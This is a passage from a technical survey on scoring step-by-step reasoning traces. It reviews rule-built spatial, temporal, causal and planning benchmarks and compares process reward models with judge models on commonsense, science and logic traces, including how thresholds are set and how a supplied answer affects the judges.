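The test rejects "The bus reaches the station after 9:35" because it holds in only 83% of the arrangements, though most people would accept it with "probably" in front. The program can't treat that 83% as a probability because the premises don't say that all arrangements are equally likely.

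The test also does not require correct reasons. A trace that consists only of "Nora will be in time" passes, and so does a true step that cites the wrong premise, an error that Kamoi and colleagues' solver would detect.

### Taking out the walk

Without the third premise, most adults would still say that Nora will probably catch her train, because station bus stops are usually near the platforms. But the program finds some arrangements in which she catches it and others in which she walks for an hour and misses it, so the check can no longer determine whether a reasonable person should accept the step "Nora will be in time".

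The program can still compute the missing premise. The bus arrives by 9:50, so the conclusion holds if the walk takes less than 10 minutes. But the program can't check whether that is a fair assumption about a station, and REVEAL's annotators disagreed on this kind of judgement. Putting the premise back makes the step checkable again, but it turns a commonsense question into arithmetic.

### Spatial relations

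*StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) generates stories about the positions of lettered objects. Its program links the objects in a chain and gives each neighbouring pair one of eight relations, such as "left" or "top-right". It writes each relation as a sentence, using templates from crowd workers, and shuffles the sentences. The question asks where one object is relative to another. There are nine possible answers, because two objects can also overlap. Each link between the two objects is a *hop*, and the longest questions need ten. Some stories contain distracting sentences.

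Every StepGame question has a single answer because each relation is a fixed move on a grid, so "left" means exactly one square to the left. Suppose a mug is to the left of a lamp and a phone is to the right of the mug. The phone and the lamp are in the same square on the grid, but on a real desk the phone could be between the mug and the lamp or on the far side of the lamp.

Exact rules don't guarantee exact labels, because the sentences also have to match the rules. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that 14 of StepGame's 214 templates were wrong. Several reversed left and right, and one sentence meaning "above and to the right" stood for three different relations. In the stories without distractors, faulty sentences affected 7.64% of one-hop questions and 54.29% of ten-hop questions. That growth is about what chance predicts. If each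 sentence has a 7.64% chance of being faulty, the chance of at least one fault in ten sentences is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0764)^{10} \approx 55\%$$

A judge model could therefore have lost marks on the original stories for reading them correctly. After Li and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty sentences, a program that recognised the templates and applied the grid rules solved the benchmark without a mistake.

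StepGame scores only answers, even though its rules determine the relation between any two objects that a trace might mention. *SpaRC and SpaRP* (2024) generates reasoning paths for spatial questions. SPARE, a later method for labelling steps, has used these paths.

Long chains are still hard for models. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, given the stories as plain text, answered 99% of one-hop questions correctly but 58% of ten-hop ones. Turning each story into a grid that showed only the relevant objects raised the ten-hop score to 84% but lowered the one-hop score to 92%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in keeping track of the chain, so a wrong step in a StepGame trace may be weak evidence about a model's grasp of space.

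*Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Li, Hogg and Cohn, 2024) uses a more natural setting, furnished rooms from a 3D simulator. Some descriptions state a viewpoint, such as looking in from a door in the southern wall, to make clear whose left is meant. "Left" no longer implies a fixed distance, so the premises often allow several arrangements. A solver accepts an answer if it holds in at least one of them.

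This test is weaker than the one in the bus example, and if used there it would accept "The bus reaches the station after 9:35". It suits questions about what could be true but is too lenient for a step that says what must be true. The result also depends on how the solver represents the room. When the description included distances, the solver was more likely to find no possible arrangement on a 9 × 9 grid than on a 12 × 12 one. This benchmark, too, scores only answers.

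### Time

*Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) divides temporal reasoning into two skills. It has 2,800 generated questions on the order and timing of events, such as which entity "was the R17 of E69" in 1932, and 1,850 on calculating with dates and durations. For the calculation questions, 15 annotators suggested question types, and the researchers wrote programs that fill in new values and compute the answers.

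The codes prevent models from relying on remembered facts. Fatemi and colleagues give an example using a list of Chelsea football coaches and their dates. Gemini Advanced correctly named the coach before Pochettino but got the same question wrong when codes replaced the names. The model may well have known the first answer without using the dates, though a single example proves little. Test of Time scores only answers, so it can't show which method a model used.

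In *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the steps as well. Their questions use Allen's interval algebra, in which exactly one of 13 relations holds between any two events. For example, a film can end before dinner starts, end exactly when dinner starts, or start before dinner and end during it. The last of these relations is called *overlapping*.

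Two relations between events sometimes determine a third. If the film ends before dinner and dinner ends before a phone call, the film ends before the call. But if the film overlaps dinner and dinner overlaps the call, the film could end before the call starts, just as it starts, or during it. According to *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), 97 of the 169 ways to combine two relations leave only one possibility. In the other 72, a step that picks one possibility is an error unless another premise rules out the rest.

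Zhou and colleagues control the difficulty of their questions with a formula. For a question with $n$ events, it is

$$D = n^{1.75} \times \bar{w}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight of the stated relations. The weights run from 0.8 for "equals" to 2.0 for relations such as "overlaps". With an average weight of 1.46, three events give a difficulty of about 10 and ten events give about 82. The formula predicted accuracy well, with a correlation of −0.96 between difficulty and the models' scores.

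Models have to write their reasoning in a set format, and a solver compares each step with everything the premises imply. On 1,200 questions, Zhou and colleagues found that mid-sized models had a process-error rate of about 28%, which they call "spurious guessing". Some smaller models did the opposite, reasoning validly and then choosing the wrong answer. The solver can find both faults without human labels. However, it can only read the set format, so it would not be able to check a remark such as "dinner was probably still going on".

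### Cause

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the *CLadder* dataset from causal graphs, which show what directly affects what. It contains about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each question describes a graph in words, gives some probabilities, and asks about an association, the effect of an action, or what would have happened if something had been different. A program computes the answer using the rules of causal inference.

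A small example shows what such rules can check. Suppose half of all days are cold. Leila lights the stove on 90% of cold days and 10% of warm ones. She drinks tea on 80% of cold days and 20% of warm ones, whether or not the stove is lit. A model writes:

1. Leila drinks tea more often on days when the stove is lit.
2. So lighting the stove makes her more likely to drink tea.

Step 1 is correct, since she drinks tea on 74% of the days with a lit stove and 26% of the others. To test step 2, the program works out what would happen if someone lit the stove every day, whatever the weather. Causal inference marks such an action with "do":

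$$P(\text{tea} \mid do(\text{stove})) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

The result is also 0.5 if nobody ever lights the stove, so step 2 is wrong. The cold explains both the stove and the tea.

The check depends on a complete list of causes. In a real kitchen, the stove might also boil the kettle, or warm the room so much that Leila no longer wants tea. Such possibilities make everyday causal steps hard to judge, and CLadder's rules exclude them. The dataset includes a generated explanation for each question, but its main score is based only on the yes-or-no answers.

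*ACCORD* (2025) uses counterfactual questions to separate what a model knows from how well it reasons. A program can make these questions any length, whereas most commonsense questions need only one or two hops. Models' scores fell below chance after a moderate increase in length. They may have done worse than random guessing because they chose answers that are true in the real world but false under the question's premises.

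### Everyday scenarios and physical situations

Rules can also describe more familiar settings. *SCoRE* (2025) contains 100,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. A program builds them from *scenario schemas*, which list the entities, relations and logical rules for a type of situation. Each question comes with an explicit chain of reasoning, 2 to 11 hops long in the 2025 version and 1 to 30 in a later one. (The similarly named mSCoRe, by Ngo and colleagues, is a different benchmark, and its reference steps don't come from rules.)

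The best model in the 2025 tests answered 69.78% of SCoRE's questions correctly and 47.91% of the hard ones. These scores cover only final answers, although a program could also use the chains to check steps. Errors often came from rare knowledge, inconsistent logic or reading too much into simple questions. The last of these isn't always bad reasoning, since a model could be marked wrong for thinking of a realistic exception that the schema's rules leave out.

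Physical situations are harder to reduce to rules. *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,112 questions about videos and images, mostly of robots and people carrying out tasks. In one video, an agent in a supermarket is holding an onion, and the model has to choose the agent's next action. The expected answer is to put the onion in the plastic bag in the cart. A rule could establish that this action is possible, but knowing that it comes next requires some familiarity with shopping.

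A vision-language model wrote the reference reasoning for these questions and many of the questions themselves. People then checked both, added or deleted reasoning steps, and removed about 12% of the questions as off-topic or trivial. Judge models score new traces on ten criteria, including spatial reasoning, physical causality, safety and missing steps. The benchmark therefore scores reasoning as well as answers, but its scores depend on human checking and the judge models' ratings.

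### Exact step labels from planning problems

Rules can supply both test questions and training data for PRMs. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) start from planning problems, which they write in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language that planning programs can read. Each problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, and each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow.

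A planner finds an optimal sequence of actions to reach the goal. At each state along the way, the generator samples several other actions, including impossible ones. It sorts each sampled action into one of five categories, gives it a reward between 0 and 1, and turns it into an English sentence.

To illustrate the categories, suppose Mia is in the hall with the key to the locked study, and her goal is to hold a book that is in the study. The kitchen opens only onto the hall.

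| Category | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Not executable | Pick up the book | 0 |
| Dead end | Drop the only key down a drain | 0.25 |
| Backtracking | Walk into the kitchen | 0.5 |
| Suboptimal | Turn on the hall light | 0.75 |
| Optimal | Unlock the study | 1 |

Walking into the kitchen counts as backtracking because Mia has to come back to the hall with nothing changed. Turning on the light wastes a move but isn't backtracking, because she doesn't have to undo it.

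The planner makes the categories exact, but the reward values are a design choice, and they combine whether an action is possible with how much it helps. Picking up the book from the hall is impossible, while the other four actions are possible and differ only in how much they help. Under the rule proposed earlier for everyday questions, turning on the light would be an idle step, not an error. Anyone who wants to convert these rewards into correct-or-incorrect labels has to decide which values count as correct.

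Pisano and Navigli generated 984,974 labelled planning steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains, such as stacking blocks, delivering goods and moving between rooms. This required no human annotators or graphics processors. They trained PRMs on existing data alone and on existing data plus the planning steps. To test the PRMs on unfamiliar rules, they kept the Rooms domain out of the training data. The table gives first-error F1 before and after adding the planning steps.

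| PRM | ProcessBench, before | ProcessBench, after | Rooms, before | Rooms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Math-Shepherd data | 30.4% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1, PRM800K data | 46.9% | 49.3% | 63.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5, PRM800K data | 60.6% | 62.9% | 25.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5% | 73.6% | 17.3% | 90.3% |

The gains on Rooms are large, so the PRMs learned something that applies to new rules. But the Rooms steps come from the same kind of templates as the training data, and the gains on ProcessBench are much less even. Pisano and Navigli report an average relative improvement of 13.4% on ProcessBench. Most of it comes from the weak PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, which improved by 45%, while the strongest PRM barely changed.

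The PRMs also improved on science and logic questions. Pisano and Navigli examined 100 cases by hand and found that the PRMs trained with planning data were better at noticing unjustified assumptions. They suggest that learning to check an action's conditions encourages this. The skill would be valuable for everyday traces, but they didn't test the PRMs on commonsense questions.

Their template sentences are accurate but stilted, so they mixed the planning steps with other data for their main experiments. Those experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from exact labels and how much from more training data.

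### Whether rule-built scores carry over

Rule-built questions have exact labels and a practically unlimited supply of new items, which models can't have memorised. But their language is simpler, and the rules leave out most background knowledge. None of these studies tests whether a scorer that finds errors in rule-built traces also finds them in everyday ones, though there is some indirect evidence from answer scores and from training.

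Rajpal and colleagues tested three models on StepGame and on ReSQ, a set of 610 yes-or-no questions about real places that people described in their own words. ReSQ questions need at most two hops, so the fairest comparison is with StepGame's one-hop and two-hop questions. All of these scores are for plain text.

| Model | StepGame, all lengths | StepGame, one and two hops | ReSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
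| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.0% | 86.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3% | 95.5% | 82.6% |

The models rank in the same order on both sets, but three models would do so by chance one time in six. The differences between them are smaller on the natural questions in ReSQ, where GPT-5.1 leads Llama by less than 6 points, compared with 18 on short StepGame questions. GPT-5.1 also scores 13 points lower on ReSQ, even though ReSQ has two answer options instead of nine, which makes guessing easier. On this small sample, the rule-built StepGame test overstated how well the best model handles ordinary descriptions.

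Methods may carry over less well than rankings. Converting stories into grids improved scores by up to 42 points on StepGame but by at most 5 on ReSQ, partly because ReSQ has no long chains. The conversion also becomes less reliable as the language gets harder. Models extracted spatial relations with an F1 of 94% to 95% on StepGame, but only 78% to 88% on SpaRTUN, a generated set with more complicated descriptions.

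Training results are more discouraging. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six models of up to 12 billion parameters on Test of Time or on TRAM, a multiple-choice collection that covers the order, duration and frequency of events. Accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points on the type of question used in training, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on the same type of question in the other dataset. A trial with a 32-billion-parameter model gave small and mixed effects, including one gain of 3.7 points.

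Abbood and colleagues also estimated which abilities improved. Training on temporal questions helped most with questions that depend on everyday or social knowledge, and less with those that depend on logic or calculation. When they trained models on difficult logic and mathematics instead, those two abilities improved but average accuracy on temporal questions stayed almost the same. This suggests the models mainly lacked knowledge of how long things take and in what order they usually happen. Questions built from rules tend to supply that knowledge or avoid the need for it. Still, a test can rank models well even if training on it improves them little.

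Rule-built questions are therefore most useful for screening. A judge model that accepts "The bus reaches the station after 9:35" can't be trusted to notice unsupported steps in harder material, but rejecting it shows only that the judge can follow stated constraints. An evaluator can learn more by writing each question in two versions, one that gives the walking time and one that leaves it out. A program labels the steps of the first version, and people label those of the second. A judge that does well on the first and badly on the second probably has trouble with the missing knowledge, since the rest of the question is the same.

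## Testing existing scorers and judges outside mathematics

Most publicly available PRMs were trained on mathematics. Molfese and colleagues tested five of them, along with eight judge models, on ReTraceQA. Their results are the most direct evidence of how existing scorers handle everyday reasoning. Without the official answer, the PRMs averaged a first-error F1 of 21.1%, and the judges averaged 55.0%.

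### Thirteen scorers on commonsense traces

The table gives each scorer's results, averaged over the four question sets. The researchers tested the PRMs only without the answer.

| Scorer | Type | Correct traces accepted | First errors located | F1 | F1 with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 80% | 28% | 40.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 87% | 17% | 27.7% | – |
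| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 79% | 10% | 16.5% | – |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 76% | 9% | 16.3% | – |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | PRM | 94% | 2% | 4.4% | – |
| o1-mini | Judge | 78% | 52% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge | 84% | 49% | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 86% | 48% | 61.4% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Judge | 82% | 46% | 59.2% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge | 51% | 60% | 54.6% | 54.4% |
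| GPT-4o-mini | Judge | 64% | 48% | 54.1% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Judge | 87% | 37% | 52.1% | 64.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Judge | 27% | 49% | 34.7% | 32.4% |

The best PRM scored below every judge except Mistral Small. The PRMs' main fault is leniency. Depending on the question set, they accepted 72% to 90% of correct traces on average but located only 10% to 17% of first errors.

To see how low these scores are, imagine a scorer that never reads the trace. It flags a random share $p$ of traces and, in each one, names one of the $K$ steps at random. It accepts $1-p$ of the correct traces and locates $p/K$ of the first errors. With the best choice of $p$, its score is

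$$F_1 = \frac{2}{(\sqrt{K}+1)^2}$$

That is about 14% for traces of eight steps. Two of the five PRMs did only slightly better than this, and the smallest did much worse because it flagged almost nothing.

Some judges are too strict instead. DeepSeek-R1 located more first errors than any other scorer but rejected about half of the correct traces. Mistral Small rejected nearly three quarters of them.

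Six of the eight judges did better when given the answer. Even with the answer, o1-mini flagged 89.8% of the flawed traces but located the first error in only about 68%. It also placed the error in late steps more often than the annotators did, perhaps because it sometimes detected an error's consequence before the error itself.

### What a threshold can fix

A PRM gives each step a score, so using one to detect errors requires a threshold below which a step counts as an error. Molfese and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for three of the PRMs. For the two Skywork models, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate part of CommonsenseQA.

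Suppose a PRM gives the steps of a trace the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ and the threshold is $t$. It accepts a correct trace only if every score is at least $t$. If the first error is at step $k$, it locates that error only if

$$s_k < t \le \min(s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})$$

In the flawed upholstery trace, the error is in step 2. If a PRM scored steps 1 and 2 at 0.93 and 0.78, a cut-off of 0.5 would miss the error, but a cut-off of 0.85 would find it. If the scores were 0.74 and 0.78, no cut-off would flag step 2 without also flagging step 1, which is sound.

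The threshold also affects the F1 score in a way that is easy to misread. On CommonsenseQA, the Math-Shepherd PRM accepted 95.3% of correct traces and located 4.2% of errors, for an F1 of 8.0%. On StrategyQA it was stricter, accepting 58.7% of correct traces and locating 18.7% of errors, for an F1 of 28.4%. The F1 more than tripled even though the plain average of the two accuracies fell from about 50% to 39%. Some of the low PRM scores may therefore come from a badly placed threshold. But tuning doesn't guarantee a good score, since the Skywork models had thresholds tuned for CommonsenseQA and still scored only 3.7% and 16.4% on it.

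### Science and logic questions

A newer benchmark tests more scorers on different subjects. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-BEN*, collected 3,595 traces from nine areas, about half of them flawed. The science questions cover biology, chemistry, physics and computer science, and come from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style set with up to ten options per question. The logic questions cover five kinds of reasoning:

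- deduction from stated premises
- induction, or inferring a rule from examples
- abduction, or finding the cause that explains an observation
- analogy
- a mixture of these

Fifteen models wrote the traces, and a language model then divided them into steps of similar size. Three annotators looked for the first error in each trace and recorded its type and cause. Those labelling science questions had a degree in the subject. When annotators disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could change their labels, in up to two rounds. The researchers discarded about 15% of the traces, including any with a wrong final answer in which the annotators found no error. Discarding those traces makes sense for physics, but for everyday questions it could remove reasonable arguments for an answer other than the official one.

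Sun and colleagues tested 13 PRMs and 11 judge models. The table shows first-error F1 for some of them, with the judges' extended thinking turned off.

| Scorer | Type | ProcessBench | Science | Logic | All nine areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3% | 42.3% | 33.4% | 37.4% |
| VersaPRM | PRM | 51.5% | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | PRM | 73.6% | 30.8% | 27.1% | 28.8% |
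| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 77.8% | 31.1% | 26.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5% | 27.5% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | Judge | 83.4% | 63.5% | 64.0% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Judge | 79.8% | 55.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Judge | 72.7% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Kimi K2 | Judge | 75.2% | 48.3% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Judge | 65.9% | 35.8% | 37.4% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Judge | 52.6% | 23.9% | 21.0% | 22.3% |

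Every scorer does worse outside mathematics, but the best judge drops much less than the best PRMs. Gemini-3.8-flash leads the best PRM by about 5 points on ProcessBench and by 26 on LSR-Ben. Weaker judges don't have this advantage. Qwen3-32B scores slightly below the largest PRM, and Llama 3.3 70B scores below several PRMs a tenth of its size.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fails on LSR-Ben in the same way as on ReTraceQA. Averaged over the nine areas, it accepts 78% of correct traces and locates the first error in 18% of incorrect traces. On abduction, it locates only 2% of first errors.

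Two of the PRMs were trained on material outside mathematics. VersaPRM, trained on machine-labelled traces in many subjects, beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 7.6 points on LSR-Ben, though it is 22 points worse at mathematics. The comparison slightly favours VersaPRM, because Sun and colleagues tuned its threshold separately for each area but used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's own correct-or-incorrect predictions. Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL, which Pisano and Navigli trained partly on planning problems, beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by only 2.3 points.

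### Extended thinking

Sun and colleagues also let seven of the judges reason at length before giving a verdict.

| Judge | ProcessBench, off | ProcessBench, on | LSR-Ben, off | LSR-Ben, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4% | 84.4% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 80.1% | 50.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 76.5% | 36.7% | 45.4% |
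| Qwen3-14B | 59.4% | 76.0% | 34.4% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.3% | 75.7% | 34.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1% | 73.6% | 29.3% | 32.5% |

Extended thinking improves GPT-5.5 about as much on LSR-Ben as in mathematics. On LSR-Ben, it gains most in physics and abduction, around 15 points each, and least in analogies, 2 points. The small Qwen models gain far more in mathematics than on LSR-Ben. With extended thinking, Qwen3-4B overtakes GPT-5.5 without it on ProcessBench but remains far behind it on LSR-Ben. A small model can use the extra time to redo a calculation, but not to recall a fact it never learned.

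Sun and colleagues suggest that judges overthink analogies, which depend on surface similarities in meaning. The evidence is mixed, since thinking lowered the analogy score for three of the seven judges and raised it for the other four.

### The errors that scorers overlook

Sun and colleagues compared types of error using the four best PRMs and the four best judges. They counted an error as missed if the PRM or judge flagged nothing or only a later step, and counted a false alarm if it flagged an earlier, sound step. A *knowledge error* uses a false fact from outside the question, while a *factual error* contradicts something the question states.

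| Type of error | PRMs, missed | PRMs, false alarm | Judges, missed | Judges, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 67.2% | 14.1% | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| Factual | 51.2% | 21.7% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Logical | 50.5% | 23.8% | 25.1% | 30.0% |
| Computational | 54.7% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 27.9% |
| All | 52.7% | 22.7% | 26.6% | 28.6% |

PRMs are worst at detecting knowledge errors. This is a problem for everyday questions, where false facts are the most common kind of first error. But LSR-Ben contains only about 200 knowledge errors, nearly all of them in the science questions, and PRMs might be better at detecting false claims about everyday things.

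Sun and colleagues conclude that judges tend to report too many errors and PRMs too few. The false-alarm figures support this only weakly, because they cover only flawed traces and GPT-5.5 accounts for most of the difference. It raised a false alarm on 41.7% of these traces, while the other three judges averaged 24.2%, close to the PRMs. On correct traces, the four judges were more lenient than the four PRMs, accepting about 73% compared with about 62%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge will be stricter than a PRM.

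### Checking facts and checking inferences

REVEAL labels facts and inferences separately, so it can show whether a scorer that judges one well also judges the other well. Jacovi and colleagues gave several models a step and a Wikipedia paragraph and asked whether the paragraph fully supported the step. In a second task, the models judged whether a step followed from the question and earlier steps. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

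| Verifier | Facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier | 88.4% | 47.3% |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9% | 77.6% |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3 | 81.4% | 59.4% |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2% | 59.4% |

The T5 classifier, a fairly small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, was the best at checking facts and the worst at checking inferences. The other four models, which the researchers prompted with examples, tended to label inferences correct. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current judges perform.

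Lee and Hockenmaier conclude from these results that the two skills correlate only weakly, and that using one model for both may work badly. The evidence is thin, because the correlation is about 0.1 across the five verifiers in the table but about 0.7 without the T5 classifier. A safer conclusion is that a specialised fact-checker may be poor at judging inferences. Among general models, the better fact-checkers may also be better at judging inferences, though four models are too few to tell.

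Other skills seem more closely correlated. Lee and Hockenmaier found a high correlation in PRMBench between noticing contradictions and noticing missing premises. Finding errors and picking traces with right answers were also correlated, with an $R^2$ of 0.69. Both results come from mathematics, where a missing premise is much easier to identify than in commonsense reasoning.

Jacovi and colleagues also compared having a model give one verdict on a whole trace with having it judge each step separately and rejecting the trace if any step failed. Judging each step raised GPT-3's macro-F1 from 35.6% to 71.9% and PaLM 2's from 61.9% to 76.4%. However, about 80% of the traces were incorrect, which favours a method that rejects a trace for a single bad step. The gain might be smaller on a set with more correct traces.

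### How much of the fall comes from the subject

The three benchmarks differ in more than their subjects.

| | ProcessBench | ReTraceQA | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that wrote the traces | 12 | 7, all small | 15, small to large |
| Average number of steps | 7.1 | About 7 to 8 | 13.7 |
| Division into steps | By a language model | At blank lines | By a language model |

A scorer can do worse on longer traces even if its error rate per step stays the same. If it wrongly flags each sound step with an independent probability of 1.3%, it will accept 91% of correct traces at ProcessBench's average length, 84% at LSR-Ben's, and 76% at the deduction traces' average of 21 steps. Locating an error also gets harder, because the scorer has to accept every sound step before the error. How a trace is divided matters for similar reasons, and *Reasoning Jury* warns that the error rate per step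 depends on how finely a program splits the trace.

Human disagreement also limits how high any score can go. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. Where both labels specified a step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time. A scorer may be marked wrong for choosing a step that another expert would have chosen.

A few scorers have results on more than one benchmark, which helps separate these causes. The ProcessBench figures for GPT-4o and o1-mini come from Zheng and colleagues' original tests.

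| Scorer | ProcessBench | ReTraceQA | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5% | 40.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5% | 27.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.6% | 52.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.9% | 61.4% | – |
| o1-mini | 87.9% | 62.3% | – |

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o score almost the same on ReTraceQA as on ProcessBench, so commonsense traces aren't harder for every scorer. The PRMs score about 30 points lower on ReTraceQA, even though its traces are of similar length, which suggests that much of what they learned applies only to mathematics. Much of the benefit of o1-mini's extra reasoning may also be limited to mathematics, since its lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 26 points on ProcessBench to 1 on ReTraceQA. These are reasonable inferences rather than controlled results, because the tests used slightly different prompts and nobody has run all of these scorers on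 traces matched for source and difficulty.

LSR-Ben is weaker evidence about subject matter, because its longer traces and specialist content probably account for part of every scorer's drop. Even Llama 3.3, which has no specialised mathematical training, loses 30 points there.

### Newer judges, with and without the answer

ReTraceQA tested judges from early 2025 or before. Published tests of late-2026 judges on commonsense traces are hard to find. The closest is a September 2026 physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, which tested eight judges, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 237 traces.

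Without the reference answer, Fable 5 flagged 73% of flawed traces and passed 96% of sound ones. The weaker judges did much worse, and one flagged almost every trace. On average, the eight judges located the exact first error in 26.1% of flawed traces. The traces answer very hard questions, so a judge might locate everyday errors more easily, but the study can't show that.

Yeadon and colleagues' more useful finding for everyday evaluation is that giving judges the correct answer raised their balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed traces flagged and the share of sound traces passed. Exact location of errors improved much less, to 37.9%. A rule that flags every trace with a wrong final answer would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on the same traces without reading any reasoning, but it would miss every process error, where the answer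 is right but the working is flawed. The judges showed no improvement on the 24 traces of this kind either. They flagged 8.3 percentage points fewer of them, though with so few traces the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3.

The researchers then gave seven of the judges false answers labelled as correct. When the false answer matched a flawed trace's conclusion, the share of traces flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound trace, the share flagged rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of these new flags, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the trace, although the researchers had not changed the trace.

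The official answers to commonsense questions, such as those in CommonsenseQA, are often doubtful. A judge that sees these answers for unfiltered questions could therefore report nonexistent errors in sound reasoning traces.

Even on ReTraceQA's filtered questions, showing the eight judges the official answer reduced the share of correct StrategyQA traces they accepted from 71.7% to 60.2%. GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 75.1% to 39.4%. The reason is unclear, but a judge that has just read an official answer may be less likely to accept different reasoning that reaches it.

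### Choosing a scorer

A strong judge model is the best starting point for locating errors in everyday traces. It should work without the official answers unless someone has checked them. If the evaluator supplies them, the evaluator should report results separately for traces with right and wrong final answers, since the judge can detect the wrong ones by comparing their final answers with the official ones. Giving the judge a false official answer on a few traces will show how much it relies on that comparison.

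A judge can also explain what is wrong with a step, while a PRM score can only indicate which steps are faulty. In *Reasoning Jury*, models retried 877 problems after receiving feedback on their traces. They got 71.2% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also told what had gone wrong and how serious it was.

PRMs are still worth considering when there are too many traces for an expensive judge, but an evaluator who only wants to pick good answers may not need one. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) compared PRMs and ORMs under the same conditions. Each came in two versions, one that outputs a score directly and one that first writes out its checks. In mathematics, the direct PRM beat the direct ORM. Across 14 subjects drawn from MMLU-Pro, the direct versions were about equal, and the ORM that wrote out its checks was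 the best overall.

The PRM that wrote out its checks did badly in those subjects. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to long reasoning traces. Small mistakes in judging steps add up, and a scorer that stops at the first error can't reward a model for correcting itself. The training data also contributed. A language model produced the labels, and the researchers kept only written checks that agreed with them. This left 94,156 examples for the PRM and 171,780 for the ORM, and changed the mix of trace lengths. Better labels might therefore narrow the gap.

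*GPRM* (2026) reports more favourable results for PRMs outside mathematics. In a test of whether a scorer rates correct answers higher than incorrect ones, its 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.71 on MATH, 0.67 on MMLU-Pro and 0.58 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These results don't conflict with the low scores on LSR-Ben, because choosing between whole answers is a different task from locating an error. For the same reason, an ORM's success at choosing answers doesn't help someone looking for process errors.

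### Setting thresholds and calibrating scores

An evaluator needs to test any scorer on labelled traces like the ones it will judge. For a PRM, the evaluator also needs a separate labelled set to choose the threshold. The evaluator tries a range of thresholds on that set, records how many correct traces the PRM accepts and how many first errors it locates at each threshold, and then fixes one threshold before looking at the test set. If no threshold gives an acceptable balance, the evaluator needs a different scorer.

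The tuning set shouldn't be too small. For PRMs that output raw scores, Sun and colleagues chose thresholds with 40 traces per area, half of them flawed. If a PRM locates 30% of errors overall, its measured rate on 20 flawed traces could easily fall anywhere from 10% to 50%. On 200 such traces, the likely range narrows to about 24% to 36%. With a threshold tuned on 40 deduction traces, VersaPRM accepted only 10.5% of the correct deduction traces in the test. The small sample may have led to a poor threshold, or there may have been no good threshold to find.

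Math-Shepherd's results on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA suggest that one threshold may not suit every kind of question either. An evaluator should at least check the acceptance rate on each question set before combining the results.

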